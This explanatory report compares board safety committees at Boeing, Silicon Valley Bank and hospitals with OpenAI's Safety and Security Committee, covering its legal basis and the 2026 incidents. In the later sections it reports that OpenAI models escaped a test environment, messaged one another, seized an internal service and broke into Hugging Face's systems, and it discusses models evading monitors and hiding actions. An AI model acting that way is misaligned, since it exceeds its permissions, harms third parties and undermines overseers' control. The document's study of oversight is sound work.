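Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had a board risk committee, the kind of committee Boeing lacked before 2019. Federal Reserve rules require large bank holding companies to have a board risk committee with an independent chair and at least one member who has managed risk at a large, complex firm. The committee must meet at least quarterly, and the chief risk officer must report directly to both the committee and the chief executive. The parent company's risk committee met 18 times in 2022, up from seven in 2021.

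Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led its review of Silicon Valley Bank, published in April 2023 (Federal Reserve, 2023). The review's first conclusion was that the bank's board and management had failed to manage their risks. It found that management had not given the directors adequate information about risk, and that the directors had not held management accountable.

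The bank's treatment of interest rate risk shows how a report can mislead a committee. Since 2017 the bank's own model had sometimes shown more of this risk than its internal limit allowed. In April 2022 managers changed the model's assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank. They had little evidence for the change, which lowered the measured risk even though the bank still held the same bonds. A director who looked only at whether the figure was within the limit would have seen an improvement, so the committee needed to ask what had changed and what the old method would have shown. After the bank failed its tests of whether it could survive large withdrawals, managers also adopted less cautious assumptions for those tests.

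The chief risk officer was best placed to raise such questions. The San Francisco Standard's *Fed faults itself, Silicon Valley Bank executives for collapse* (2023) reported that the job was vacant for roughly a year. The bank's disclosures to shareholders suggest about eight months, from late April 2022 to around the end of the year. During that time the committee met often but lacked the one executive with a duty to report to it on risk across the bank. Executives' pay depended on short-term profits and the share price and included no incentives for managing risk.

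Outside supervisors did not make up for the board's weakness, although they had plenty of data. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, from early 2022 the bank failed a quarterly earnings check, and from the end of that year it also failed a check on its ability to meet withdrawals. In May 2022 examiners criticized the board's oversight and the bank's risk management. When the bank collapsed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. But supervisors had underestimated how vulnerable the bank was and had not pressed it hard enough to fix the problems they found. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) recommended guidance that would make examiners look at future risks as well as current financial indicators.

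Federal Reserve staff wrote the main review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in under seven weeks. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) cautions that they had the benefit of hindsight and that longer study might lead to different conclusions. The Federal Reserve was also partly responsible for the failure it was judging, although the reviewers had not directly supervised the bank.

Research on larger groups of banks is more encouraging. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk management of about 70 US bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was well paid relative to the chief executive and its risk committee had experienced members and met often. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. The score combines several features, so it does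 not isolate the effect of a committee. The findings suggest, though, that a committee works better alongside a powerful risk officer, which Silicon Valley Bank lacked for most of 2022.

### Hospital quality committees

Hospitals, unlike the Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank cases, allow a comparison between many organizations with a committee and many without one. Jiang, Lockee and colleagues made this comparison in *Board engagement in quality* (2008), using a 2006 survey of several hundred chief executives of US hospitals and health systems. About 60 percent of the boards had a quality committee. Those boards were more likely to follow other recommended practices for overseeing care, and their hospitals had lower death rates for six common conditions, including heart attack, stroke and pneumonia.

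In a follow-up study the next year, *Board oversight of quality*, the same researchers compared specific board practices with death rates and with how often hospitals gave recommended treatments. Hospitals with a quality committee again did better, especially if doctors took part. So did hospitals whose boards set goals for quality, put it on their meeting agendas and considered it when evaluating executives.

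Jha and Epstein (2010), in *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care*, surveyed the board chairs of about 1,000 nonprofit US hospitals, and roughly three-quarters responded. Fewer than half named quality of care as one of their board's top two priorities. Boards of high-performing hospitals were considerably more active in overseeing quality than boards of low-performing ones. At the low-performing hospitals, 58 percent of chairs thought their hospital performed better than the typical one, and none thought it performed worse. Many of these chairs could have checked their hospital's performance, because hospitals already published figures on their treatment of common conditions.

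*Hospital Board and Management Practices Are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance on Clinical Quality Metrics* (Tsai, Jha and colleagues, 2015), a study of hospitals in the United States and England, suggests that a board might affect care through its hospital's managers. Managers monitored clinical quality more closely where boards paid more attention to it, and better-managed hospitals provided better care.

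These studies cannot show that creating a committee saves lives. A well-run, well-funded hospital may set up a quality committee and also hire more nurses, and the nurses may account for the lower death rate. Hospitals with committees also tend to have other good practices, so the effects are hard to separate. If a hospital instead creates a committee after a scandal, the committee will be associated with poor results that it did not cause. Surveys may also be skewed because chief executives who care about quality may be more likely to reply, and they may overstate what their boards do. A stronger study would follow hospitals before and after they created a committee and compare them with similar hospitals that did not.

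### What carries over to AI developers

Directors of an AI developer incorporated in Delaware owe the same oversight duty as Boeing's directors did. A model's ability to help someone build a weapon is arguably as central a risk to its developer as listeria was to Blue Bell. But courts are most willing to enforce the duty when a company has broken a law, and they are reluctant to hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a case against Citigroup's directors, including a claim that they had ignored warnings about the mortgage market. A danger that no law addresses may therefore fall outside the duty in practice, although new AI laws could change this.

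The duty also protects the company and its shareholders more than the public. Boeing's shareholders could claim damages because the crashes cost the company billions of dollars. If an AI model harms outsiders at little cost to its developer, shareholders will have little to claim. A private company's shareholders may also be too few, or too close to management, to sue.

The practical lessons carry over more easily. If an AI developer changes a safety test or a danger threshold, its committee should see the results under both the old and new versions. Silicon Valley Bank's directors should have seen the same comparison when the bank changed its interest rate model. A vacancy at the head of the safety team should concern the committee as much as a bad test result. The gap between Boeing's senior managers and its other employees on safety culture is one more reason to give directors direct access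 to the people who run the tests.

Board committees in these older industries can compare what management tells them with what regulators and other outsiders find. Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, bank examiners can demand confidential records, and hospitals answer to inspectors and accrediting bodies. AI developers face much lighter supervision, so their directors depend more on management for information.

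AI safety committees also have less to measure. A hospital board can compare its heart attack deaths with those of similar hospitals, and a bank's directors can see its losses in dollars. Airlines and manufacturers have decades of data on accidents and near misses. An AI safety committee has to judge the risk of disasters that may never have happened, using tests that may become outdated when the next model arrives. It may not find out for years, or ever, whether its judgment was sound.

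An AI safety committee has an easier task than Boeing's in one respect. Boeing's directors could never have checked the bolts on every airplane, but an AI developer releases only a few major models a year, so its committee can examine each one in detail before release. However, every copy of a model has the same flaws, so a flaw the committee misses could reach millions of users on the same day.

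## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: members, powers and legal basis

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a small group of directors who can hold back a new AI model. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT. On paper, it is stronger than Boeing's safety committee, which can only make recommendations. Its authority rests on a board resolution, a contract and agreements with two state attorneys general. The public can read the California agreement in full, but OpenAI has published neither the resolution nor the contract.

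### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and later added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and could dismiss its chief executive. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. One of the four, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The directors had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff. Nearly all employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Three of the four directors then left the board.

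Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in a 2024 interview that the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

One of those processes was the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor. Either company needed the body's approval to release the most capable models, but Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the body had reviewed it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the incident in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she said that the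 model did not present a huge risk but that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

The trial also covered the launch of another model, GPT-4 Turbo. Tasha McCauley, who left the board with Toner, testified that Altman had been dishonest about it. Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, said a board cannot accept such conduct. Musk's lawyer had asked Schizer to assume these facts, so his testimony does not establish what Altman did.

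After Altman's return, the board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion because they had lost trust in Altman, but that his conduct had not required them to remove him. It also found that concerns about product safety had not caused the decision. That finding can be consistent with Toner's account, because directors may distrust what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews without being worried about a particular product. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

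### From an advisory group to an independent committee

OpenAI (2024) announced its first Safety and Security Committee on May 28, 2024. Two weeks earlier, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a research team on controlling future AI systems, had left the company. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, recalled that Leike had accused OpenAI of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favor of "shiny products".

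Bret Taylor, the chair of the board, also chaired the new committee. The other original members were three directors, Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, and five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Six of the nine worked for OpenAI, and Altman was the boss of the other five. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June after he became a director.

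This committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Delaware law allows only directors to exercise a board's delegated power, so a committee that included five staff members could hardly have been given more authority. Its first task was to review OpenAI's safety processes within 90 days, with help from outside advisers.

The review led OpenAI to announce in September 2024 that the committee would become independent, with four members (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on, while Altman, Taylor and the employees left. Morris thought OpenAI had removed Altman to address concerns about conflicts of interest. However, Altman remained on the full board and so kept a say in who sits on the committee.

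Management would brief the new committee on safety tests before major releases and send it regular reports on models in use. The committee had already reviewed the test results for o1, a model trained to reason step by step. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 four days before the announcement.

### What "authority to delay a release" leaves open

The committee's main power is oversight of model launches, which OpenAI said it would exercise "along with the full board". This oversight would include "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

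"Along with the full board" could mean that either body can delay a release on its own, or that the committee needs the board's agreement. The difference matters most when directors disagree or when the full board cannot meet before a launch.

It is also unclear whether the committee has a veto. It effectively has one if its members decide when their concerns have been addressed, because they can then withhold a model indefinitely. If the chief executive or the full board decides, the committee can only delay a release. OpenAI did not explain whether a release must wait for the committee's approval or goes ahead unless the committee objects.

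The wording covers releases and launches but does not mention training or use inside the company. A model can cause harm before its release if thieves steal it, if it breaks out of a test environment, or if employees rely on it to write important software. A committee with no authority until launch would have no say over these risks when they arise.

The nonprofit's board had adopted a written resolution on the committee's authority the day before the announcement. That resolution may answer some of these questions, but the only public part is a short passage that later appeared in the California agreement. The passage makes the committee responsible for overseeing safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". The word "development" suggests that the committee may examine training, even if it can't stop anything until later.

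### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would hold about 26 percent of the company, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The foundation controls the company through special shares that give its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them.

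OpenAI originally wanted to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that plan after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both supervise charities, and both set conditions for not objecting to the revised plan.

One condition was that the committee stay in the foundation. This places it outside a company whose investors want a return. But a committee gets its power from the board that appoints it, and the foundation's board does not manage the company. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate statute, the company's own directors normally do that. The foundation can replace those directors, but that is a slow and drastic way to stop a product launch.

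The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) requires a contract between the foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The company's directors can cancel a resolution on their own but not a contract. Section 122(18), the newer Delaware provision on agreements between a company and its shareholders, probably makes such a term lawful.

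The memorandum also confirms that the committee can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. The committee could therefore stop a model that had passed every required test, for instance if its members thought the tests were out of date. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power among the commitments that Attorney General Kathy Jennings obtained.

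These terms are stronger than those in the 2024 announcement. A halt has no set time limit, and the clause does not mention the full board. But the memorandum describes both a right to approve and a power to halt, so it is unclear whether a launch must wait if the committee is slow or divided. The contract may resolve this. The memorandum adds only that the approval right must be "consistent with current practice", and OpenAI has never described that practice in detail.

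The agreements do not clearly extend the power to training or internal use either. An order to add safeguards during training would be a safety measure in the ordinary sense, and the committee's remit includes development. But the phrase "up to and including halting the release" implies that stopping a release is the most the committee can do, and OpenAI could reasonably argue that stopping a training run goes further.

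### A duty to put the mission first

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities, benefits all of humanity. Directors of a public benefit corporation usually have to balance this kind of mission against other interests. OpenAI had to put the exception in its certificate of incorporation, and it gives a director who votes to delay a profitable model much firmer legal protection than directors normally have.

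It is less clear what counts as a safety and security issue. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, points out that the definition includes all actions and decisions of the committee's members. The mission-only rule therefore applies to any matter the committee takes up. But this does not establish which of the company's decisions must go to the committee. Kolter might see a plan to give an AI agent access to customers' bank accounts as a safety issue, while the person in charge of the launch might see it as a product decision.

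Kolter can find out about such plans through his position. The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board and cannot sit on the company's, but Kolter is an observer on the company's board. He can attend every meeting of that board and its committees. He also receives all the information that its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. But these rights depend on what management tells the directors, so he would not learn of a failed test this way if nobody reported it to the company's board.

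### Who can enforce the agreements

The California memorandum is an agreement between the state's attorney general and the nonprofit. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides agree in writing. If OpenAI took away the committee's power to halt releases, the attorney general could ask the court to order OpenAI to restore it. The memorandum sets no fines and gives no enforcement rights to employees, users or the public, who would probably have to persuade the attorney general to act.

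California's attorney general has several ways to learn about a breach:

- The foundation must give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and OpenAI must promptly hand over the contract and any material amendments to it.
- The foundation must give at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission or a material reduction in the foundation's special rights as a shareholder. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a step at the foundation's expense.
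- Senior company staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year.

The right to notice does not let the attorney general veto a change, so stopping one would still mean persuading OpenAI to drop it or going to court. Oddly, the regular meetings involve a different committee of the foundation. The memorandum does not require Kolter or his colleagues to meet the state's lawyers, although they would be the first to know if management had ignored the Safety and Security Committee.

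Delaware's conditions accompany a "Statement of No Objection". Under Delaware law, the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. This gives her grounds to go to court if the foundation's directors abandon its purpose. She is also entitled to advance notice of significant governance changes.

The foundation could enforce the contract itself or dismiss the company's directors, and could act much faster than a court. However, most of the foundation's directors would then be acting against a board they also sit on. The attorneys general are the only enforcers with no seat on either board, and they depend largely on OpenAI for information.

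### From safety tests to the committee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governs how a model reaches the committee. This second version dates from April 2025, six months before the restructuring. It was still in force in September 2026, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that the company was rewriting it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High model significantly increases an existing danger, for example by enabling a person with basic training to make a known biological weapon. A Critical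 model could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI may not release a High model without sufficient safeguards, and a Critical model needs them even during development.

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Before release, staff run a set of automated tests. For each test, they have already set a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. They send the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI. The group considers the scores but is not bound by them. It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for closer study, such as trials by human experts or outside testers.

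If the group rates the model High, staff prepare a Safeguards Report, which describes the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. Safeguards might include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring users or limiting access to customers OpenAI has vetted. The group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger safeguards.

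The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group is a management committee that only advises. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework.

The framework gives the Safety and Security Committee "visibility into processes" and allows it to review decisions and demand reports, but only the full board has an express power to reverse a decision. No clause requires the committee to see or approve a model before release. This is hard to reconcile with the California memorandum, which gives the committee a right of approval and lets it halt a release on its own authority. The memorandum is later and carries more legal weight, but an employee who followed the framework exactly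 could launch a model without hearing from the committee.

Changes to the framework raise a similar problem. In September 2024 OpenAI promised an integrated safety framework that the committee would approve. Under the 2025 document, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the chief executive decides. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with California and EU law, makes the committee's role somewhat clearer. It requires staff to present material updates to the committee "for oversight", but does not give the committee a right to reject them. Silicon Valley Bank's managers removed a risk from their reports by changing an assumption, and a committee that cannot reject a new threshold might be unable to prevent a similar mistake.

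The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Management makes this judgment under heavy competitive pressure, so this is a natural case for the committee to use its power to halt a model that the thresholds would allow.

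### Critics and Kolter's account

O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, reported that Kolter sees the committee's job as covering "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons and cyberattacks to the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, including the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever delayed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

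Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the control held by OpenAI's nonprofit "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 board tried to do so by dismissing Altman, but its failure seems to support Weissman's point.

Kolter testified at the Musk trial in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", as quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026). He said that its questions or requests for more data before its "final review" had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that the committee had met no pushback. His mention of a final review suggests that the committee examines models before release, even though the framework does not require it.

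This is the best public evidence that the committee affects what OpenAI does, but it is thin. Kolter spoke of requests rather than orders, and the public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or whether management would have waited anyway. Managers may have agreed because they knew the committee could compel them, or because the requests did the company little harm. Stronger evidence would be a long delay to an important model that management badly wanted to release, but no such case is on record.

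The overlap between the two boards is a more basic problem. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so three of the committee's four members were overseeing a company they also helped direct. OpenAI had promised to appoint a second director who would serve only the foundation. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who also joined the committee. If the four earlier members all remain, a majority of the committee's five members still sit on both boards.

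OpenAI can reply that the mission-only rule binds these directors in both roles, and that the California memorandum requires them to take yearly training on their duties. The overlap also has some advantages, since a director who sits on both boards hears about a product early and can vote against it at the company as well. But a director who has spent months supporting a launch at the company may find it hard to judge the same launch impartially, and legal duties can do little to change that.

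Critics also worry about the committee's size and resources. Its members have other jobs, with Kolter running a university department and D'Angelo serving as chief executive of the website Quora. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Nathan Calvin, who co-wrote the report, had told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. The committee can question the about 200 people who work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the company it is supposed to check, so it has no equivalent of an audit committee's outside auditor. At the trial, Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

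The foundation could fix this without asking for new powers. Under the California memorandum, the company must provide the staff and resources that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. That board could demand a team of engineers who work only for the committee, but most of its members are also directors of the company, which would bear the cost.

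Outsiders cannot settle most of these arguments, because OpenAI does not publish a committee charter or minutes. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of why a model was dangerous could help someone misuse it, but this does not explain why OpenAI withholds the resolution and the contract, which are very unlikely to contain such details. Kolter's two formal requests became public only because he had to testify in a lawsuit.

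OpenAI reportedly plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. If it listed on the New York Stock Exchange, the company's audit committee would have to publish its charter, but the Safety and Security Committee would not, because it belongs to the foundation.

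## OpenAI's committee and the incidents of 2026

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee came under strain in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. Weeks later, OpenAI released its first model rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, and in the fall it dismissed three safety employees, who wrote to the committee in protest. The committee also gained a new member and a new source of information from outside researchers working inside OpenAI.

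### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model it never meant to release, could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The models got out of that environment. Between July 11 and July 13, while looking for answers to the test, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident".

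Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its own models. The company found the connection the next day, informed Hugging Face and made the matter public on July 21. On July 25 it stopped training and running the research model.

OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report on the incident that there had been earlier warnings. In May an internal team noticed models leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about a test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. About a week later, the models' activity knocked out an internal service, and responders discovered that the models had gained control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, but the models were back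 on the internet the next day. Axios covered the missed signals under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The models returned to the internet eleven days after the June alert, whereas Boeing's directors had more than four months between the company's two crashes. A committee of part-time directors would probably not have intervened in time, even if managers had reported everything promptly. The leaders in charge of responding to incidents had themselves not yet grasped how much the messages between models mattered. Directors could have done more good beforehand by asking who had the authority to stop a test and what would require that person to use it.

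OpenAI now plans a new protocol to set severity levels that trigger escalation and to clarify who can pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. The protocol's published outline does not assign any of those decisions to the committee.

OpenAI ran the main investigation itself. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped check OpenAI's findings. Two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the models' behavior and planned to publish a separate report. According to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation.

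### What the committee is known to have done

The committee was informed by late July, if not earlier. OpenAI said the committee was overseeing its review of the incident and staff were regularly briefing the members on new security controls, which had slowed research. OpenAI also promised to take the finished review to the committee and to management's Safety Advisory Group.

These statements show that the members received reports and could ask questions, but not that the committee changed anything. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that the response teams had reported regularly to executive leadership. It added at the end that the investigation and repairs had been "subject to review through OpenAI's established safety governance processes", and then described the committee's role in general terms. That wording would be accurate whether the committee had sent back a weak repair plan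 or only listened to one presentation.

Neither the committee nor its chair, Zico Kolter, appears to have published an account of the incident. The public does not know when the members first heard about the models' behavior, or whether anyone had told them about the warnings in May and June. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee failed to act on a warning or never received one. They could investigate that question at Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank because they had access to internal records.

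The incident also exposed a limit in the committee's formal powers. Its clearest power is to halt a release, but OpenAI had no plan to release the model that did most of the damage. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that outside testers could not have caught the problem by testing a finished model, because it arose much earlier in development. A safety committee that becomes involved only before a launch would also miss such problems.

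OpenAI restricted some training afterward. Its *Pacing our model development* describes the largest planned run of one kind of training as still on hold, while smaller runs and other research continued. The committee's part in that decision is not publicly clear. The agreements with the attorneys general leave open whether the committee's authority extends to training, and if the committee had ordered the hold, that would have shown that it does.

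### The release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra was a more direct test of the committee because this time OpenAI wanted to release the model. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in its safety framework. It released GPT-6 Astra 27 days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating, which meant the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use.

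The committee had reason to examine Astra closely. On July 19, during a separate test, an unreleased model from the same family had regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, using material left over from the earlier break-in. OpenAI stressed that the unreleased model differed from Astra in its post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior. That may answer the concern, but a careful director would have wanted to see supporting test results.

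Kolter's testimony about a "final review" suggests that the committee looked at Astra, but neither Kolter nor the committee appears to have explained publicly what the members examined, whether they set conditions or whether anyone disagreed. The release alone is poor evidence of how strict the committee is, because even a strict committee could have approved Astra if the safeguards were good enough.

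Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported on September 29 that GPT-6.1 was likely to be late. The delay may reflect the committee's influence, of which Kolter's testimony gave no evidence, or managers may have pulled the model on their own initiative. It is not publicly established that the committee was involved.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

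Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The committee now has two members, Christiano and Kolter, who can question a technical report in detail.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he believed there was a meaningful risk that rapid progress in AI would soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control. He put this risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, but cautioned that these numbers were personal judgments and did not come from a precise model. He thought the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined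 the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

Much of Christiano's concern is about AI systems that do AI research. Once they can do all of it, each improvement would produce better automated researchers, which could then make further improvements. He thinks this might produce more progress in algorithms within six months than the field has made in almost a decade. He also fears that training models to earn as much reward as possible may lead them to evade human control and hide what they have done.

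Both dangers could arise inside OpenAI before it releases anything, when the committee's authority is least certain. Christiano wrote that developers can slow their work when necessary. If he concludes that a training run should stop, the committee may have to find out whether it can order the company to stop the run or only ask it to.

The OpenAI Foundation also made Christiano, like Kolter, a non-voting observer on the company's board. Both men can follow the company's business without voting on its commercial plans, so neither will have to judge the safety of a launch he has already approved as a company director.

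Christiano's government job raises a different conflict. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced AI models, so a member of OpenAI's committee could have influenced the government's view of OpenAI or its competitors. A footnote to the foundation's announcement commits him to recuse himself, in his government role, from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Christiano did not discuss the government post in his statement.

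The recusal covers rivals' models as well as OpenAI's. However, he may already have learned confidential information about those rivals, and his government colleagues may still have to evaluate models from a company he helps oversee. The government also loses an experienced evaluator's help with that work.

Christiano asked the public to judge OpenAI, and every other developer, by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee has given outsiders very little to judge by that standard. He could help by persuading his colleagues to publish a charter, or a short statement after each major release.

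### Three dismissals and a letter

In October 2026 the committee received a letter from Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety and alignment employees whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before. The letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, was also addressed to the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

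The letter answers several allegations, some of which may have been no more than rumors:

- **A leak to the press.** All three denied giving The Information, a technology news site, material for an article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.
- **Contact with outsiders.** Korbak and Balesni said that their jobs required close work with outside organizations and that they had followed the rules as they then stood. Balesni said he had kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and discussed the work with board members and senior executives.
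- **An executive's email.** Wang had permission to use the account for recruiting. She said that she later asked the IT department to remove her access, that it failed to do so, and that she reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes.
- **A board-level memo.** The three had heard allegations about a shared memo but said that OpenAI had never raised the matter with them.

This is only the employees' side. OpenAI does not appear to have published the evidence behind the dismissals, and a company can have good reason to dismiss people who share confidential material. The committee is better placed than the public to find out what happened. If Balesni discussed his work with board members, some directors could check part of his account from memory.

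The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety evaluators inside the company, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. They also asked it to publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, with clear rules for working with outside safety organizations.

Their other recommendation was to preserve the monitorability of advanced models, meaning how well people can detect a model's intentions from the reasoning it writes as it works. They warned that monitorability was getting worse and said OpenAI should not adopt designs that reduce it further. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI estimated that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running.

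Korbak and colleagues also warned that the dismissals had made their former coworkers afraid to speak. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the concern is plausible. Some Boeing employees had a similar fear, and a committee with no staff of its own depends largely on employees to tell it what managers leave out. OpenAI might regard the dismissals as an ordinary personnel matter, but it defines safety so broadly that the committee could still take them up as a safety issue. The committee does not appear to have replied in public.

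### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

On September 12, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Ten days later, the company set out what it wanted them to do. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the plan had four areas of work and seven principles, one of which gave OpenAI time to fix problems before evaluators made them public.

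The program began in November with the four organizations named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each with a considerably different assignment. Apollo Research and METR test AI models for dangerous behavior, Goodfire studies how models work internally, and Transluce is a nonprofit research lab.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
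| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and correct training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a report to follow |

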